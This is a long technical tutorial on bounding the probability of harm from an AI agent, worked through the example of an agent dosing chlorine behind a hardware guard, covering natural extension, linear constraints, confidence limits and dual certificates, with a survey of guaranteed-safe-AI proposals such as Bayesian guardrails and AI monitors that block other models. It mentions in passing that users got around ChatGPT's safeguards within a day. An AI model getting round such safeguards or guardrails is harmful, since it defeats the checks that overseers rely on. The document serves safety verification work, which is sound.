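# Computing upper probabilities of harm by natural extension and linear programming

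## What is computed, and from what

Natural extension starts with justified bounds on the probabilities of a few events and finds the tightest bounds that follow for another event. It does not require a complete probability distribution. If the other event is a harm an AI system might cause, the main quantity of interest is the *upper probability* of harm, which is the largest probability the harm could have without contradicting the starting information. For a model with finitely many outcomes, this number can be computed exactly by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

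Starting information is nearly always incomplete. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, an introduction to the statistician Peter Walley's work, Miranda distinguishes two reasons. The evidence may be too thin or conflicting to settle a probability, or a person could in principle arrive at one but lacks the method or computing power to state it precisely. An engineer describing an AI agent in operation tends to face both problems, with a test record for one component, a manufacturer's figure for another, and very little information on how the two interact.

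### A water plant

Suppose an AI agent doses chlorine at a water plant. A hardware guard sits between the agent and the pump and should block any order above the safe dose. Let F be the event that the agent orders an overdose and G the event that the guard fails to stop it. G must be defined even when the agent orders no overdose, so a guard that would have let one through counts as failed. The harm H, an overdose reaching the water, is the event that both F and G occur.

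A *world model* describes the possible outcomes of an AI system's actions and what its builders know about their probabilities. The set of all outcomes that the model distinguishes is its *possibility space*, and a single outcome is an *atom*. The model used here has four atoms: an overdose order with a failed guard, an overdose order that the guard blocks, a failed guard with no overdose order, and neither. The *harm event* is the set of atoms in which the harm occurs, which here contains only the first. The possibility space can be built from the events themselves, so nobody has to list it in advance. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig do this by taking every logically possible combination of the events happening or not happening, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*.

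The plant's engineers can defend three statements:

- P(F) ≤ 0.02
- P(G) ≤ 0.05
- P(G given F) ≤ 0.3

Each is an *assessment*, a stated bound on a probability, an expectation or a conditional probability. The third is much looser than the second because whatever causes the agent to order an overdose, such as a faulty chlorine sensor, may also prevent the guard from detecting it. The guard's ordinary failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails when the agent orders an overdose.

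Expectations are taken of *gambles*, which are real-valued functions on the possibility space, so called because their values can be read as payouts that depend on the outcome. The chlorine concentration at the tap is a gamble if the model's atoms are fine enough to determine it. An event is the gamble that equals 1 where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere. Its expectation is the event's probability, so a bound on P(F) is the same sort of assessment as a bound on a mean concentration. Under a single exact distribution, the probabilities of events determine every expectation. Miranda points out that this fails when there are only bounds, because the same bounds on events can be compatible with different bounds on an expectation. The theory therefore starts from gambles and treats events as a special case.

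### From a set of distributions to one number

Many probability distributions over the four atoms satisfy all three assessments. Together they form the *credal set*, written M in the formula below.

 Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, give the usual definition, a closed and convex set of probability measures; convex means that any mixture of two members is again a member. The upper probability of harm is the largest value that any member gives to H, and the *lower probability* is the smallest:

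upper P(H) = max { P(H) : P in M }, lower P(H) = min { P(H) : P in M }.

For the water plant, the upper probability of harm is 0.006, the highest probability given by any distribution that satisfies the three assessments. The lower probability is 0, because a distribution that puts all its weight on "neither" also satisfies them. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.05 would give 0.001, but that step requires F and G to be independent, which is not one of the three assessments.

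*Natural extension* derives these bounds, the tightest on a new event or gamble that follow from the assessments alone. Miranda illustrates it with a contestant who draws a green, red or black ball. A first prize pays 10,000, 5,000 or 0 euros respectively, and the contestant values it at 5,000 or more. A second pays 0, 5,000 or 9,000, and the contestant values it at 4,000 or more. The task is to find the least that a third prize, paying 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000, must be worth. Whatever the colour, the third prize pays at least 2,000 euros plus a fifth of the second, so its expectation is at least 2,000 + 800 = 2,800. No higher bound follows from the assessments. Searching the credal set for the distribution least favourable to the third prize gives the same answer. Linear programmers call these two approaches the dual and the primal program.

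Precise input probabilities can also leave a gap between the lower and upper probabilities of an event. In an example from Walley and colleagues, three football teams play one another, and someone gives a precise probability to each of the 27 possible patterns of results. The probability that team X wins the tournament can still be anywhere from 0.325 to 0.53, because five of the patterns end in a tie on points that goals or a random draw must break. Adding rough bounds on X's chances in those five cases narrows the range to about 0.40 to 0.49, even though the bounds for one of the five are 0 and 1 and so add no information.

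Such a bound is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If the agent orders overdoses with probability 0.05, then 0.006 is not a valid upper bound on the probability of harm. Even with accurate inputs, the bound does not cover harm by routes missing from the model, such as delivery of the wrong chemical.

### From Boole to Walley

George Boole posed this problem in 1854, almost a century before linear programming. In *The Laws of Thought*, he asked what the probabilities of some events imply about the probability of another. According to Walley and colleagues, Boole saw that the answer is generally a pair of bounds. His best method treated the probabilities of the atoms as unknowns, wrote the given information as linear equations and inequalities, and eliminated the unknowns one at a time. For two logically independent events, for example, it shows that the probability of at least one occurring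 lies between the larger of their probabilities and the sum of the two.

Bruno de Finetti solved the inference problem for exact, unconditional probabilities, in effect by reducing it to linear programming. He later called the result the fundamental theorem of probability. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999) credit the logician Theodore Hailperin with the explicit linear program, published in 1965, and with the proposal to let the inputs be intervals. Several others reached the same program independently, including Nils Nilsson, whose "probabilistic logic" brought it into artificial intelligence in 1986. Walley's 1991 book supplied the general theory, which includes bounds on the expectations of arbitrary gambles, allows conditional assessments, and uses natural extension as the rule of inference.

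### Why AI safety asks for the number

Testing finds failures, but a clean test record does not by itself bound the failures that remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues this using the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release. Users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper proposes that developers instead provide a quantitative guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. A society could then set a limit, such as how often per year harms of a given size may occur, and check a system against it.

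"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the true probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. An upper probability computed exactly from a finite model is a Level 9 result, where "true" means true relative to that model.

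Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as returning a *set* of probability distributions for each state and action, and they name credal sets as one case. They want sets because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody has grounds for giving it a probability. Their main example is human behaviour. A world model can list a range of possible behaviours instead of including a single accurate model of a person, which would probably be unreadable. The verifier must then check the specification against each behaviour.

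Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world's complexity does not rule out modelling it well enough, because a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right, but including all of the uncertainty widens the credal set, and a wide enough set pushes the upper probability towards 1, where the guarantee is true but useless.

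### Bounding harm from a posterior instead

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from different inputs: a countable collection of theories, a prior weight for each theory, and a stream of observations. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action, and Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior ones. One of the theories is assumed to be right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts could understate a harm that the right theory predicts, while taking the most pessimistic forecast is safe but lets any implausible theory set the answer. The method therefore uses the most pessimistic forecast among the theories that are still plausible.

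Their main result for data that may drift over time uses an exact definition of "plausible". With theories ranked by posterior weight, a theory is plausible if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the plausible theories is at least the true one at every time and for every action. This condition is demanding. Their experiment has 1,024 theories with equal prior weight, so a 95 percent guarantee needs α below about 0.00005.

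In the experiment, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward passed a threshold. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent stayed safe but earned little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, episodes often ended in explosions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was one half.

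Both methods take a maximum over candidate distributions. Since mixing theories never raises the maximum, the figure that Bengio and colleagues compute is an upper probability for the credal set made of the surviving theories and their mixtures. The methods differ in where the candidates come from. For the water plant, the Bayesian method would need complete theories of how agent and guard fail, a prior that gives the true theory nonzero weight, and operating data. Its bound would then tighten or loosen as the data came in. Natural extension needs only the three inequalities, and if they are true, its bound is certain to hold. But it doesn't learn from data, so someone has to justify 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3 by other means. Bengio and colleagues list bounds that require only partial explanations among their open problems, since a full theory of the evidence will usually be too large to compute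 with. Natural extension normally works from partial descriptions, so it may be able to solve this problem, though it does not yet do so.

### The two programmes in 2026

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation supporting his line of work, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's goal as a non-agentic AI that watches, judges and blocks other models, backed by a formal safety case. The related paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues for the safety of such a predictor, the "Scientist AI", and discusses objections, including the problem of forecasts that change what they forecast.

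Dalrymple's ideas went into Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme later dropped the strand that would have trained specialised AI. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, moves £18 million from that strand to open-source tools for modelling and proof, puts cybersecurity first among the applications, and gives the end of 2027 as the closing date. Ammann also considers early international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before.

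One form of specification in Ammann's thesis is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The thesis's stated aims include imprecise probabilistic models, a step beyond deterministic and ordinary probabilistic ones. Its possible applications include water and wastewater operations.

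## Turning evidence about a world model into linear constraints

To use test records, data sheets and opinions in a linear program, engineers must express them as linear inequalities in a fixed list of unknowns. They first choose the atoms the model needs, then write each piece of evidence as an inequality in the probabilities of those atoms. Most of this is school algebra, but an error here can make the bound wrong.

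### Choosing the atoms

The first step is to list every proposition used in the assessments or in the definition of the harm. Suppose the engineers at the water plant already have F (an overdose order) and G (a guard failure), and they add B (the guard blocks an overdose order) and S (the chlorine sensor is faulty). Four propositions have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of true and false. B is true exactly when F is true and G is false, so eight of these combinations are impossible and the engineers delete them. The other eight form four pairs whose members differ only in whether S is true. If no assessment involves the sensor, the engineers can merge each pair, which leaves the four atoms of the original model.

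Merging two combinations loses nothing if every gamble in the assessments has the same value on both and harm occurs in both or in neither, because only the sum of their probabilities then appears in the program. This can be useful even in small problems. Walley and colleagues give an example with six assessments about five events, where merging reduces 32 combinations to 20 atoms. Some of those atoms combine cases where the third event occurs with cases where it doesn't, so finding the probability of that event requires finer atoms. This is why the condition for merging has to include the harm event.

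A conditional assessment such as P(G given F) ≤ 0.3 separates only three cases: F with G, F without G, and no F. The engineers must split the last case into with G and without G only because they also assess P(G) ≤ 0.05.

Hansen and colleagues describe two ways to produce the list. If there are few propositions, one can go through every combination of their truth values. If there are many propositions but few assessed statements, it is quicker to go through the true-false patterns of the statements and check whether each is logically possible, though each check can be a hard computation.

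Merging can go further, but it then loses some precision. *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision* (2013) merges combinations even when an assessed statement is true in one and false in another, which produces a mixed atom. The probability of the statement then lies between the total probability of the atoms where it is certainly true and that total plus the probability of the mixed atoms. An upper bound on harm therefore counts mixed atoms as harmful.

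Deletion needs more care than merging because it sets a combination's probability to exactly 0. Deleting the eight combinations above was safe because B is defined by F and G. But "the guard never fails while the sensor is healthy" is a claim about hardware. If the engineers delete the atoms it rules out and the claim is wrong, the computed bound can be too low. Such a claim belongs among the assessments, with a number the engineers can defend, such as P(G and not S) ≤ 0.001.

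### From statements to inequalities

Let x1 be the probability of both F and G, x2 of F without G, x3 of G without F, and x4 of neither. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, express everything a domain expert is willing to state, numerical or not, in terms of such unknowns.

Two rows of the table below concern C, the chlorine concentration at the tap in milligrams per litre. These rows require a finer model in which each atom specifies a single value of C. In this model, cj is the value of C in atom j, and xj is the probability of that atom. The limits 0.05 and 0.3 come from the running example, and the other numbers are illustrative.

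| Kind of evidence | Instance at the water plant | Linear constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability interval | The guard fails with probability between 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.01 ≤ x1 + x3 ≤ 0.05 |
| Expectation bound | The mean of C is at most 1.2 | sum of cj·xj over all atoms ≤ 1.2 |
| Quantile | The 99th percentile of C is at most 2 | sum of xj over atoms with cj ≤ 2 is at least 0.99 |
| Comparison | A guard failure is at least as probable as an overdose order | x3 − x2 ≥ 0 |
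| Conditional probability | Given an overdose order, the guard fails with probability at most 0.3 | 0.7·x1 − 0.3·x2 ≤ 0 |

The comparison comes from x1 + x3 ≥ x1 + x2, which simplifies to x3 ≥ x2. In all five rows, each piece of evidence bounds the expectation of a fixed function of the outcome, which is the general form used in *Different Faces of the Natural Extension* (Utkin and Kozine, 2001). For the quantile, the function is 1 when C is at most 2 and 0 otherwise. For the comparison, it is the indicator of G minus the indicator of F.

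Often an atom only determines the concentration to within a band, say from 1.0 to 1.5. To encode an upper bound on the mean concentration, the engineers should then use the lowest value in each band. The mean of those lowest values can't exceed the true mean, so the constraint still holds.

Judgements in ordinary language can also be written as linear constraints. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, gives the example of a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose, with three judgements: the team probably won't win, a win is more probable than a draw, and a draw is more probable than a loss. The first becomes P(win) ≤ 1/2, and the other two become P(win) ≥ P(draw) and P(draw) ≥ P(loss), with ≥ because linear programs can't use strict inequalities. Together, these constraints imply that the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, even though the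 judgements contain no explicit numbers.

Evidence should be entered into the program in its original form. Walley shows that first converting such judgements into an interval for each outcome loses information. The intervals are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. They allow a win to have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which contradicts the judgement that a win is more probable than a draw.

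### Conditional assessments

A conditional probability is a ratio of two unknowns, so it isn't linear as it stands. The plant's third assessment is

P(G given F) = P(F and G) / P(F) ≤ c, with c = 0.3.

If P(F) is positive, multiplying both sides by it gives

P(F and G) − c·P(F) ≤ 0.

In terms of atoms, this is x1 − 0.3·(x1 + x2) ≤ 0, or 0.7·x1 − 0.3·x2 ≤ 0, the last row of the table. The left side is the expectation of a gamble worth 1 − c if both events occur, −c if F occurs without G, and 0 if F does not occur. Walley and colleagues interpret this gamble as a bet on G, at price c, that is called off unless F occurs. The constraint is linear because c is a known number. An interval for the conditional probability gives two such inequalities, one for each endpoint.

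When P(F) = 0, x1 and x2 are both 0, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 and holds for any c. The linear form therefore allows every distribution in which the agent never orders an overdose, even though the ratio defining P(G given F) is undefined for them. These extra distributions cannot raise the plant's harm bound, since they all give the harm probability 0. Questions conditional on F need more care.

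Contradictory evidence is a more serious problem. Suppose one engineer says that the guard fails on at most 30 percent of overdose orders, and another says that it succeeds on at most 30 percent. They can't both be right, because the two percentages must add up to 100. But the linear forms, 0.7·x1 ≤ 0.3·x2 and 0.7·x2 ≤ 0.3·x1, can both hold, though only when x1 = x2 = 0. The program then returns an upper probability of harm of 0, which makes the system appear perfectly safe. Hansen and colleagues describe the same effect and note that some theories of coherence rule it out with stricter conditions. A positive lower bound on P(F) would also expose the contradiction, but the engineers can add one only if they have evidence for it.

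### Evidence that does not fit

A quick way to test whether a statement can be expressed as linear constraints is to mix, in equal parts, two distributions that satisfy it. If the mixture violates the statement, no collection of linear constraints can express it exactly, because a mixture of two distributions that satisfy a linear constraint also satisfies that constraint.

Independence fails this test. F and G are independent if both are certain, and also if both are impossible. In an equal mixture of these two cases, F and G each have probability 0.5, and so does their joint occurrence, but independence would require a joint probability of 0.25. For the plant, independence means x1 = (x1 + x2)·(x1 + x3), which is not linear because the right side contains products of unknowns.

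A bound on the variance of C is also not a linear constraint when the mean is not fixed. The variance is E(C²) − E(C)², and the second term is the square of an unknown. For example, a concentration fixed at 1 has variance 0, as does one fixed at 3, but an equal mixture of the two has variance 1. A bound on the second moment, E(C²), is linear and can replace the variance bound. If the mean is at most 1.2 and the variance at most 0.09, then E(C²) ≤ 0.09 + 1.44 = 1.53. This bound is valid but loose, since it would allow a mean of 0.5 with a variance of 1.28. If the engineers also know that the mean is at least 1.0, they can measure deviations from the midpoint, 1.1. The mean is at most 0.1 from the midpoint, so E((C − 1.1)²) ≤ 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, which removes most of the slack.

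The third troublesome kind of evidence compares two unknown conditional probabilities. "A faulty sensor at least doubles the guard's failure probability" means P(G given S) ≥ 2·P(G given not S). Clearing the fractions gives

P(G and S)·P(not S) ≥ 2·P(G and not S)·P(S),

which has a product of unknowns on each side. Druzdzel and van der Gaag run into this with a medical network, where the statement that needle sharing makes HIV infection more likely becomes an inequality between products of two unknowns. A statement about how two causes act together becomes an inequality with ten terms, each containing four unknowns. There are easy exceptions. If P(S) is known to be exactly 0.01, the sensor statement becomes 0.99·P(G and S) ≥ 0.02·P(G and not S), which is linear. Two conditional probabilities with the same condition are also harmless, because their denominators cancel.

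Engineers can always leave out a non-linear statement or replace it with a weaker linear one that follows from it. The credal set then grows or stays the same, so the upper probability cannot fall and remains a sound bound. For this reason, Druzdzel and van der Gaag first compute bounds from the linear statements alone, and they note that these bounds may not be tight.

In an example from Druzdzel and van der Gaag, four statements about HIV left the probability of infection, given needle sharing and intercourse without a condom, anywhere between 0 and 1. They considered that interval useless, so they drew 10,000 joint distributions at random from those compatible with the statements, treating all compatible distributions as equally likely, and worked with the resulting spread. This produces an expected value, which may be what a medical decision needs. But equal likelihood is an additional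 assumption that none of the four statements supports. For a bound on harm, the vacuous interval from 0 to 1 more accurately describes what the evidence establishes.

### Confidence limits as inputs

Natural extension assumes that every judgement is true. Utkin points this out in separate work, which proposes a second layer of probabilities to express uncertainty about the judgements. The assumption matters most when the judgements come from statistics. Suppose the plant's three figures come from tests: the agent gave no overdose order in 149 runs, the guard had no failures in 59 checks, and the guard blocked all nine overdose orders that the engineers injected. The agent's own runs produced no overdose orders to block, so the third test is informative only if injected orders resemble real ones. When n independent tests produce no failures, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound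 a proportion, sets the one-sided 95 percent upper limit at the failure probability p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The limits are 0.020, 0.050 and 0.283, which match the assessments of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3 once the last is rounded up.

Over many repetitions of the testing, each limit falls below the true value at most 5 percent of the time. If the engineers enter all three limits as certain, the program returns 0.006 with no indication that the chance of at least one being wrong can be as high as 15 percent. With 20 limits from independent tests, each wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error is 64 percent.

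One repair is to report the error separately, beside the bound. The plant's result is then an upper probability of 0.006 with at least 85 percent confidence. To restore 95 percent confidence, the engineers divide the permitted error by three and compute each limit at 98.3 percent. The limits rise to about 0.027, 0.067 and 0.366, and the upper probability of harm rises to about 0.0099. Both confidence levels rely on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent.

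The figure 0.006 is 0.3 times 0.02 and does not use the limit on P(G). If the engineers chose the other two limits before seeing the data, they can count only the errors in those two. If they compute several bounds and keep the lowest, they have to count the errors in all the limits, because an error in any of them could have produced the lowest bound.

World models learned from data need many more limits. A Markov decision process (MDP) gives the probability of each next state after each action, and each of these transition probabilities is estimated separately. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides the total error equally among all combinations of state, action and next state, and assigns the interval from 0 to 1 wherever nobody has tried the action. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides it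 only among transitions that are not deterministic, so each gets a larger share. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the equal split as the state of the art when every transition probability needs an interval. With 100 states and five actions there are 50,000 transitions, so a total error of 5 percent leaves one in a million for each. For a failure that never occurred in testing, getting a limit as low as the original 95 percent one then takes only about 4.6 times as many tests.

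The other repair folds the error into the bound itself. Let u be the upper probability computed from the assessments, and ε the probability that at least one assessment is false. If all are true, the harm has probability at most u, and otherwise at most 1. Therefore

P(H) ≤ (1 − ε)·u + ε = u + ε − u·ε,

which is below u + ε. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive this formula for a single claim about a system's failure probability, and their examples show how demanding it is. To support a failure probability of 0.001 by arguing for 0.0001, an expert must be 99.91 percent sure of the stronger claim. They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a system. Apart from three doubters, the group was about 90 percent confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, but the average failure probability implied by their judgements was itself about 0.01. For the plant,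 three doubts of 5 percent turn 0.006 into 0.155.

Adding the error is valid only if ε is the probability that the assessments are false *given the evidence actually obtained*, and P(H) is the assessor's overall probability of harm, including that doubt. A confidence level alone is not such a probability, because it describes repeated testing. For example, a guard that fails 35 percent of the time has a 2 percent chance of passing nine tests out of nine. The limit is then 0.283, and adding 0.05 gives 0.333, which is still below the true failure rate of 0.35. To turn the confidence level into a degree of belief, the engineers need a prior. If they start by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, the probability that the limit is wrong after nine clean tests is slightly below 5 percent. If they had good reason to expect a bad guard, it could be much higher.

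This step is disputed. Bloomfield and colleagues interpret all probabilities as degrees of belief, which lets them combine test data with expert judgement. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) objects that a claim about a fixed quantity is either true or false, and that treating uncertainty about it as chance inevitably produces false confidence. Engineers who accept the objection can still use the first repair, which never assigns a probability to a fixed quantity.

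Adding up doubts is also uninformative when they are large. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers the claim that developers would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim rests on three subclaims, about detecting a new kind of cyberattack (48 percent confidence), revising the safety case (81 percent) and removing the system (56 percent). The doubts sum to 115 percent, which leaves no confidence in the claim. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum for general use. For this claim they multiply the three confidence figures and get about 22 percent, which they consider exact because each subclaim presupposes that the earlier ones hold.

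The two rules give nearly the same result when the doubts are small. Three doubts of 5 percent combine to 15 percent by addition and 14.3 percent by multiplication. The choice of confidence level matters much more. If the engineers can treat error rates as degrees of belief, they can use the same tests to compute the plant's limits at 99.8 percent confidence. The upper probability then rises from 0.006 to about 0.020, but the total doubt falls from 0.15 to 0.006, so the combined bound drops from 0.155 to about 0.026.

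## Writing, solving and certifying the linear program

Solving the linear program gives the upper probability of harm and a short proof that no distribution satisfying the assessments makes the harm more probable than this value. For a safety guarantee, the proof matters more than the number, because a faulty solver can return a number that is too low, and anyone can catch that error by checking the proof with simple arithmetic.

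### The primal program

Engineers first write every assessment in the form E(gi) ≤ bi, where gi is a gamble and bi is a number. They multiply lower bounds by −1, so P(G) ≥ 0.01 becomes E(−G) ≤ −0.01, and they split each exact value into two inequalities. A conditional assessment, once written as a linear constraint, has this form with bi = 0.

If xj is the probability of atom j, the primal program is to maximise

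P(H) = Σj h(j)·xj

subject to Σj gi(j)·xj ≤ bi for every assessment i, Σj xj = 1, and xj ≥ 0 for every atom j. Here h(j) is 1 if the harm occurs in atom j and 0 otherwise. Together, the constraints describe the credal set.

With the water plant's unknowns as before (x1 for both F and G, x2 for F alone, x3 for G alone, x4 for neither), the program maximises x1 subject to

- x1 + x2 ≤ 0.02 (overdose orders)
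- x1 + x3 ≤ 0.05 (guard failures)
- 0.7·x1 − 0.3·x2 ≤ 0 (guard failures given an overdose order)
- x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 = 1, with no xj below 0

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for such programs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, looking for a better value at each step. It can start here from x4 = 1, where the harm has probability 0. It can't raise x1 alone, because the conditional row requires x2 to be at least 7/3 of x1. It therefore raises x1 and x2 together in the ratio 3:7 until their sum reaches 0.02, at x1 = 0.006 and x2 = 0.014. No neighbouring corner has a better value.

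The remaining probability of 0.98 can all go to x4, or up to 0.044 of it can go to x3 before P(G) reaches 0.05. The plant therefore has many worst-case distributions. They all assign the same probabilities to the outcomes in which the agent orders an overdose, and differ only in how often the guard would have failed when there was nothing to block.

The choice of algorithm hardly matters for a problem this small. Nakharutai (2019), in *Linear programming algorithms for lower previsions*, compared three methods on the closely related problem of checking consistency and found no tangible difference in speed on small problems.

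### The dual program

Someone who distrusts the simplex method can confirm by hand that 0.006 is the maximum. The probability of harm splits into two parts:

x1 = 0.3·(x1 + x2) + (0.7·x1 − 0.3·x2)

The first bracket is P(F), which is at most 0.02. The second is the left side of the conditional row, which is at most 0. So x1 ≤ 0.3 × 0.02 + 0 = 0.006 for every distribution in the credal set.

This argument takes 0.3 times the assessment of P(F), 0 times the assessment of P(G) and 1 times the conditional assessment, and adds them up. The dual program searches for the best argument of this kind. Troffaes and Hable (2011), in *Robustness of Natural Extension*, write it as: minimise

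a + Σi λi·bi

subject to a + Σi λi·gi(j) ≥ h(j) for every atom j, with every λi ≥ 0. The λi are the multipliers. The constant a may have either sign, and it covers whatever part of the harm the weighted assessments leave uncovered.

Any a and λi that satisfy these constraints give a sound bound. The proof takes one line. For every distribution in the credal set,

P(H) = Σj h(j)·xj ≤ Σj (a + Σi λi·gi(j))·xj = a + Σi λi·E(gi) ≤ a + Σi λi·bi

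The first inequality holds because the weighted sum is at least h(j) on every atom and no xj is negative. The equality after it holds because the xj sum to 1. The last inequality holds because the xj satisfy the assessments and no multiplier is negative. This result is weak duality, and it does not require the multipliers to be optimal.

For the plant, a = 0 and the multipliers are 0.3, 0 and 1. The dual constraints then hold on all four atoms:

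| Atom | 0.3 × (overdose order) | 1 × (conditional gamble) | Sum | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| F without G | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| G without F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dual value is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0 = 0.006. Since the worst-case distribution reaches 0.006 and these multipliers rule out anything higher, both are optimal. The multiplier on P(G) has to be 0, because the worst case with x3 = 0 has P(G) = 0.006, far below the limit of 0.05. An assessment that some worst case satisfies with room to spare contributes nothing to the best proof. (The multipliers also measure how far the bound would move if an assessment changed.)

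### The corners of the dual

The dual program for the plant is small enough to solve completely. Its feasible region has five corners, and each one is an argument that an engineer could put into words:

| a | P(F) | P(G) | P(G given F) | Argument | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No probability exceeds 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Even if every run had an overdose order, the guard would fail on at most 30 percent | 0.3 |
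| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Harm requires a guard failure | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Harm requires an overdose order | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | At most 2 percent of runs have an order, and the guard fails on at most 30 percent of those | 0.006 |

The middle columns list the multipliers on the three assessments. All five bounds are valid, and the upper probability is the lowest of them. An engineer who used only the "harm requires an overdose order" argument would report 0.02, which is more than three times the upper probability but still a valid bound.

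Hansen and colleagues use the corners to derive general formulas. If all the assessments are unconditional, the corners do not depend on the assessed numbers, so each corner gives a linear formula in those numbers, and the upper probability is the smallest of the formulas' values. They apply this to a challenge problem Boole posed in 1851, with five assessed events, and obtain every formula that can determine the answer. They call the procedure automated theorem-proving in probability. It fails when assessments are conditional, because a figure such as 0.3 then multiplies the unknowns and changes the corners. Conditional assessments cause no difficulty when the program is solved for a single set of numbers, as in the table.

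### Strong duality

Weak duality shows only that the best multipliers give an upper bound on the upper probability. If at least one distribution satisfies the assessments, strong duality shows that the lowest dual value equals the highest primal value, so the best multipliers give the upper probability exactly.

The reason is a theorem that Gyula Farkas published in the 1890s. As Dvorak and Kolmogorov state it in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions* (2024), a system of linear inequalities has a solution if and only if no linear combination of the inequalities gives a contradiction. If v is any number above the upper probability of harm, no distribution satisfies both the assessments and P(H) ≥ v, so some weighted combination of these inequalities is contradictory. P(H) ≥ v must have a positive weight in that combination, because the assessments alone are consistent.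 Dividing all the weights by this one gives multipliers that prove a bound below v.

If no distribution satisfies the assessments, strong duality fails, and for any bound, even a negative one, there are multipliers that appear to prove it. Engineers therefore have to check that the assessments are consistent before they rely on a certificate.

### The dual as a set of bets

The dual also has an interpretation in terms of money. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, interpret an upper expectation as the lowest price at which a person would sell a gamble, so engineers who assess P(F) ≤ 0.02 would charge 2 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the agent orders an overdose.

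Suppose a buyer pays 0.6 cents for 0.3 of such a ticket and also takes one bet on G at a price of 30 cents, which is called off unless the agent orders an overdose. The bet requires no payment in advance. If the agent orders an overdose, the buyer gains 70 cents on the bet if the guard fails and loses 30 cents if the guard blocks the order. The atom-by-atom table for the dual lists these payouts in euros. Together, the ticket and the bet pay 1 euro if the harm occurs and nothing otherwise.

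So the engineers' own prices let a buyer assemble a ticket on the harm for 0.6 cents, and the engineers would be inconsistent if they insisted on a higher price for it. Natural extension finds the cheapest package available at their prices that pays at least as much as the harm ticket on every atom. Any cash in the package is the constant a.

Financial mathematics relies on the same duality. In a market with one trading period, riskless profit is impossible exactly when some probability distribution reproduces all the prices and gives every state a positive probability. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) includes a proof of this theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, for any finite number of states and assets. The weak-duality proof doesn't depend on treating safety judgements as bets, so readers who dislike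 that interpretation can ignore it.

### Why to accept the certificate and not the solver's word

Suppose a solver stops too early and returns the distribution x1 = 0.004, x2 = 0.016, x3 = 0, x4 = 0.98. It satisfies all three assessments, so a verifier who checks it against them will find no error. But it gives a probability of harm of 0.004, a third below the true maximum. A feasible point of the primal program that isn't optimal always underestimates the maximum, and a verifier can't detect the error from the point alone.

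If the multipliers satisfy the dual constraints, any error in the bound is on the safe side, because the bound can be too high but never too low. Checking the constraints reveals any violation, so the verifier doesn't need to know whether the multipliers came from a solver with bugs, an engineer's guess, or even the AI system under assessment.

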